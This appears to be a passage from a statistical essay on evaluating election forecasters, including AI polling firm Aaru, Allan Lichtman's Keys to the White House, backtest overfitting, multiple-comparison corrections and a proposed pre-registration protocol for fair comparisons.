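Aaru called five of the ten contests correctly, which gives an interval of 19% to 81% for its accuracy. Its probabilities look better, with a Brier score of 0.188 over all ten contests and 0.226 over the seven states, against 0.25 for saying 50% every time. But Trump won all seven states, so a forecaster who gave him a 55% chance in each would have scored 0.203, better than Aaru's 0.226, without knowing anything about the individual states.

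In Semafor's *AI polling company defends wrong predictions on the US election* (2024), Aaru's co-founder Cameron Fink defended its forecasts by saying that "a coin flip is a coin flip". That defence is reasonable for Wisconsin and Pennsylvania, where Aaru gave Harris only a slight edge, but weaker for Michigan. Fink also said that AI polling was "still more accurate" than traditional polling. If near-even calls are too close to count against Aaru, they can't support that claim either, and the remaining contests on the list are too few to test it.

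## How should a comparison be set up so that selection does not decide it?

If 100 people each call six races by tossing a coin, there is a 79% chance that at least one of them gets all six right. That person's Clopper–Pearson interval appears to rule out coin-tossing. The interval would be valid if the analyst had picked the person before the races, but not if the perfect record prompted the choice.

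In general, if K independent forecasters each have a chance q of producing a record by luck, then

P(at least one does) = 1 − (1 − q)ᴷ

Rules of thumb are selected the same way. For 18 presidential elections in a row, up to 2008, the result of the Washington Redskins' last home game before the vote correctly indicated which party would win. Coin flips would get all 18 right about once in 262,000 attempts, but people can search an enormous number of sports teams and statistics for a match. The rule then failed in three of the next four elections.

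Forecasters can become famous for a single call. ABC News' *How elections forecasters became political 'prophets'* describes Louis Bean, an economist whose 1948 book suggested that Harry Truman was the favourite. Two years later, *The Washington Post* called Bean a "political prophet" when he forecast that Senator Robert Taft would lose his seat, but Taft won. A year before the 1968 election, Bean tentatively picked Lyndon Johnson, who later dropped out of the race.

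If enough people publish forecasts, some are bound to be right. *PS: Political Science & Politics* published a special issue of academic forecasts of the 2024 presidential election. According to its introduction, *Introduction to Forecasting the 2024 US Elections*, three of the models with an Electoral College forecast predicted a win for Kamala Harris and five predicted a win for Donald Trump. Whichever candidate won, the forecasters behind at least three models could have cited a correct call.

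### Correcting for many forecasters and many measures

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of comparisons. With 100 forecasters, each needs a p-value below 0.0005 instead of 0.05.

| Forecasters | Chance that a coin-tosser among them calls 6 of 6 | Straight correct calls needed to rule out a coin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6% | 6 |
| 10 | 15% | 9 |
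| 100 | 79% | 12 |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | 16 |

The correction works even if the forecasters copy one another, because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances. It is stricter than necessary when nearly all the forecasters follow the polls. Holm's method, which is a little more lenient, compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/K, the next with 0.05/(K − 1) and so on, and stops at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold.

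In Call the Map's 2026 prediction game, for example, the winning reader's lead over the site's forecast had a p-value of 0.001 on the most favourable assumption. But that reader's entry was the best of 54, and multiplying the p-value by 54 to correct for this gives 0.053, which is no longer significant at the 5% level.

In that game the number of entries was known. For a pundit on television, K should count everyone who would have attracted the same attention with the same record, and nobody can count them afterwards. Without a list of those people, an analyst can still test the forecaster on new races and ignore the ones that made the forecaster famous.

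Choosing among measures has the same effect. Three measures of error, four groups of races and three polling averages make 36 possible comparisons. If these were independent, two equally good forecasters would have an 84% chance of differing significantly on at least one at the 5% level. The comparisons overlap heavily, so the chance is lower, but still well above 5%. An analyst can avoid the problem by naming one main measure before the election and reporting the others only as description.

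### Allan Lichtman's keys

Allan Lichtman, a historian at American University, has perhaps the best-known long record of calling presidential winners. In 1981 he and the geophysicist Vladimir Keilis-Borok developed the Keys to the White House, a system based on the elections of 1860 to 1980. It now has 13 true-or-false statements, such as that the economy is not in recession during the campaign. If six or more are false, the system predicts that the party holding the White House will lose.

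Lichtman made a call before each of the 11 elections from 1984 to 2024. In eight of them, his pick won both the popular vote and the presidency. His 2024 pick, Harris, lost both, and The National's *Election predictor Allan Lichtman explains wrong prediction amid Donald Trump's seismic victory* (2024) quotes his response: "I own up to it." The other two calls are disputed. In 2000 he picked Al Gore, who won only the popular vote, and in 2016 he picked Trump, who won only the presidency. Lichtman counts both as successes.

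His own writing before the 2016 vote supports either reading. In History News Network's *Assuming History's a Good Guide, Trump's Going to Win*, he wrote that the keys "predict the national popular vote", but also that Trump would win the presidency unless such an unusual candidate broke the pattern. PBS reported after the election that he had predicted Trump would win both the popular vote and the presidency.

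Lichtman says he had switched to predicting the Electoral College winner by the time of a *Washington Post* interview in September 2016. His reason, given in OR/MS Today's *Keys to the White House* (2020), is that Democrats now win five or six million surplus votes in California and New York, which don't help them in the Electoral College. That is a sensible reason, but there is only poor evidence that he announced the switch before the vote.

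The Postrider's *Allan Lichtman Says He Changed What the 13 Keys Predicted for 2016* (2024) points to an article Lichtman published in October 2016 that still said the keys predict the popular vote, not the Electoral College tally. The journal's editor told the site that Lichtman had submitted it the day after the interview and checked the proofs on 3 October. Lichtman replied that he had finished the article earlier and could make no substantive changes, and the editor later deferred to his account. The day after the election, an NPR host asked Lichtman why 2000 and 2016 both counted as wins, in an interview published as WVTF's *American University Historian On Election Results* (2016). Lichtman blamed Trump's unusual candidacy for a nearly contradictory election and didn't mention a change of method.

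The record can be scored without settling what he intended.

| What counts as a correct call | 2000 | 2016 | 2024 | Total | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular vote in every election | Right | Wrong | Wrong | 9 of 11 | 48–98% |
| Presidency in every election | Wrong | Right | Wrong | 9 of 11 | 48–98% |
| Popular vote to 2012, presidency from 2016 | Right | Right | Wrong | 10 of 11 | 59–99.8% |
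| Only elections where one candidate won both | Left out | Left out | Wrong | 8 of 9 | 52–99.7% |

Applying either standard throughout gives nine correct calls out of 11, which is not quite enough to rule out coin-flipping (p = 0.07). Changing the standard between 2000 and 2016 gives ten correct calls and a p-value of 0.01. Even that result would not survive a Bonferroni correction for five forecasters, and far more than five people have tried to predict presidential elections since 1984.

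Another problem with the 2016 call is that it depended on a sixth false key, the third-party key, which Lichtman marked false because he expected the Libertarian Gary Johnson to get at least 5% of the vote. Johnson got less. *OR/MS Today* notes that with that key true, the keys would, on the old reading, have correctly predicted that Hillary Clinton would win the popular vote. The tally usually given today still has six false keys, but it replaces the third-party key with the contested-nomination key, which Lichtman had left undetermined before the election.

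The keys did not clearly beat the final polls either. The two plainly disagreed in 2000, when most final polls had George W. Bush ahead, and in 2016, when they had Clinton ahead. Each side was right once if both elections are judged by the popular vote, and also if both are judged by who won the presidency. The keys were right both times only under the mixed standard, which uses the popular vote for 2000 and the presidency for 2016. Even then, being right in two disagreements out of two has a p-value of 0.5.

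Lichtman did often make his calls much earlier than the final polls. He picked George H. W. Bush in 1988, when Bush trailed by some 18 points, and in 2010 he predicted Barack Obama's re-election. Those calls beat the polls of the time, which is different from beating the final polls. In October 2026 he also forecast that Democrats would take five Republican Senate seats, and they won all five, along with four others. But he told *Newsweek* that his midterm predictions were "not based on a system" (Marsden 2026, *US Polling 'Nostradamus' Predicts Which Senate Seats Democrats Will Flip*), so they don't add to the keys' record.

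### Why backtests flatter

Lichtman and Keilis-Borok chose the keys using the 31 elections from 1860 to 1980, and the keys match the popular vote in all of them. According to *OR/MS Today*, the procedure started with the factor that best separated wins from losses for the party in power, then kept adding whichever factor helped most. A system built this way should fit its own data well, so its score on later elections is a better guide to its accuracy.

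Worthless methods can look good after tuning. Suppose an analyst tries 20 versions of a method on ten past races, and each version is no better than a coin flip at picking the winner. If the versions are independent, there is a 68% chance that at least one gets eight or more races right. If the analyst publishes that version, it will get five of the next ten right on average.

Published records often mix backtests with live forecasts. Political scientist Helmut Norpoth's model is said to match 25 of the 29 presidential elections since 1912, but eight of those 29 took place before he was born, and the model missed three of the last seven. ICPSR's *Proven forecasting model predicted Harris loss to Trump in US presidential race* distinguishes the two more carefully for another model, saying that it predicted 49 of 50 states in 2020 and "would have" called 95% of states correctly in a longer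 run of elections.

A language model may also have been trained on news from after the election it is forecasting, including who won, by how much and which way the polls missed. Prompting it to treat the vote as still to come doesn't remove that information. A model that can't recite the result may still have been trained on it, and even a vague association between a candidate and victory could be enough to move a close forecast.

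The safest test uses an election held after the model's training data ends and gives the model no access to later news. Cerina's 2024 polls met the first condition. In a backtest, a researcher who knows the result can also leak it through the prompt, as Kang may have done by rewriting the scenario for South Korea's 2017 election.

### The model that called 44 states

Zheng, Li and colleagues (2025) report in *Post-2024 U.S. Presidential Election Analysis of Election and Poll Data* that small-area estimation correctly called all 44 states that had polls after Harris became the candidate, while a simple average of the polls got Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin wrong.

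Small-area estimation improves estimates for places with little data by also using data from other places. Here the model uses the 2016 and 2020 elections to estimate how far polls miss each party's vote, allows the miss to vary by state, and corrects the 2024 polls to match. On average it multiplies a Democrat's poll share by about 1.02 and a Republican's by about 1.12. In Michigan, the polls had Harris ahead by 48.2–46.6, and the corrected figures had Trump ahead by 52.3–49.0. Trump won the state by 49.7–48.3.

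Three of the four authors had published the form of the model in 2023, so they could not have designed it around the 2024 result. But Zheng and colleagues describe the 2024 predictions as retrospective, and their paper appeared a year after the vote with no forecast dated before it. They could therefore still choose, knowing who had won, which of the earlier models to use, which past elections to train them on and which polls to include. The two versions they report called the same winners, which is some reassurance.

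Their state-by-state figures allow a fuller comparison. The last column adds a crude baseline that moves every polling margin 4.1 points towards Trump, because FiveThirtyEight's 2020 forecasts overstated Joe Biden's margin by that much on average in 14 battleground states.

| | Average of polls | Small-area model | Polls moved 4.1 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winners called | 41 of 44 | 44 of 44 | 44 of 44 |
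| MAE on the raw margin | 4.7 | 3.9 | 3.0 |
| Bias on the raw margin | 4.5 towards Harris | 0.8 towards Trump | 0.4 towards Harris |
| MAE in two-party share | 2.4 | 1.7 | 1.4 |

The crude baseline calls the same 44 winners as the model and has a smaller average error. Shifting the polls toward Trump by anything between about 1.7 and 5.8 points would have called every winner correctly, so the perfect record required only one correct judgement, that the polls would again understate his support. In the three states where the model and the polls called different winners, the model's margins were off by an average of 3.1 points, compared with 2.4 for the polls.

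When two forecasts disagree on the winner of three races and the same forecast is right each time, McNemar's exact test gives a p-value of 0.25. For vote-share error, the result depends on the units. The paired interval for the model's advantage runs from −0.6 to +2.1 points on the raw margin, which includes zero, but from just above zero to 1.2 points in two-party share. The difference arises partly because the polls leave some voters undecided, while the model's two shares often add up to more than 100%. Both intervals were also calculated as if the states were independent, which they were not.

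Zheng and colleagues' own estimates suggest that luck helped. Their preferred method puts the chance of a wrong call at 49% in six of the seven swing states and 34% in Wisconsin. They rightly reject the estimates from a standard bootstrap, which were below 0.01% for most of the states, as far too small.

The baseline in the table is also a backtest, chosen after the result was known. In 2026, Democrats beat their polling averages by 3.5 points, so the same shift of every margin 4.1 points towards the Republicans would have raised the bias to 7.6 points.

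### A protocol

For a comparison to be fair, researchers have to make most of their choices before anyone knows the result. These steps would do that for an election with many races.

1. List every forecaster in advance and publish every score, including those of forecasters who withdraw. The list supplies the K for the Bonferroni correction. Someone without an entry should do the scoring, unlike Morris's grading of FiftyPlusOne.
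2. Collect one dated forecast from each, in a file that nobody can alter, as Verasight did by freezing its simulated results. The Fourth Turning Point (2026), in *Election 2026 · The Five Historical Verdicts*, mentions 285 updates to its midterm forecast since late September. With that many versions, a forecaster could pick the best one afterwards. The file should also name the outcome, such as the popular vote or the presidency, to prevent a dispute like the one over Lichtman.
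3. Fix the list of races, and say how to treat ties, missing forecasts and races without polls. Otherwise a forecaster can skip the hard races, or an analyst can drop an embarrassing one.
4. Name the polling average, since publishers' averages differ, and the hour at which to record it.
5. Compare forecasts and polls from the same date. A September forecast should face the September average as well as the final one, since the first comparison tests skill and the second shows whether the forecast was still useful on election eve.
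6. Convert everything to two-party share, or to another common base if third candidates matter. Wait for certified results, because late-counted votes can change which side was closer.
7. Make MAE the main measure, and report bias and winner calls beside it. Bias shows whether one national error explains the result, and winner calls show whether the errors mattered.
8. Include simple baselines, such as the party that won last time and the polls corrected by their previous miss. An elaborate method should beat something that takes five minutes.
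9. Calculate the difference in error race by race, then average it within each election. The interval should use those election averages, because races on the same night share errors. If a forecaster beats the polls by 1.0 and 0.4 points in two elections and loses by 0.2 in a third, the average gain is 0.4, with an interval from −1.1 to +1.9.

The ninth step gives no interval after a single election. The analyst can still publish an interval across its races, labelled as a description of that election, and keep the same rules for the next election so that they can pool the results.
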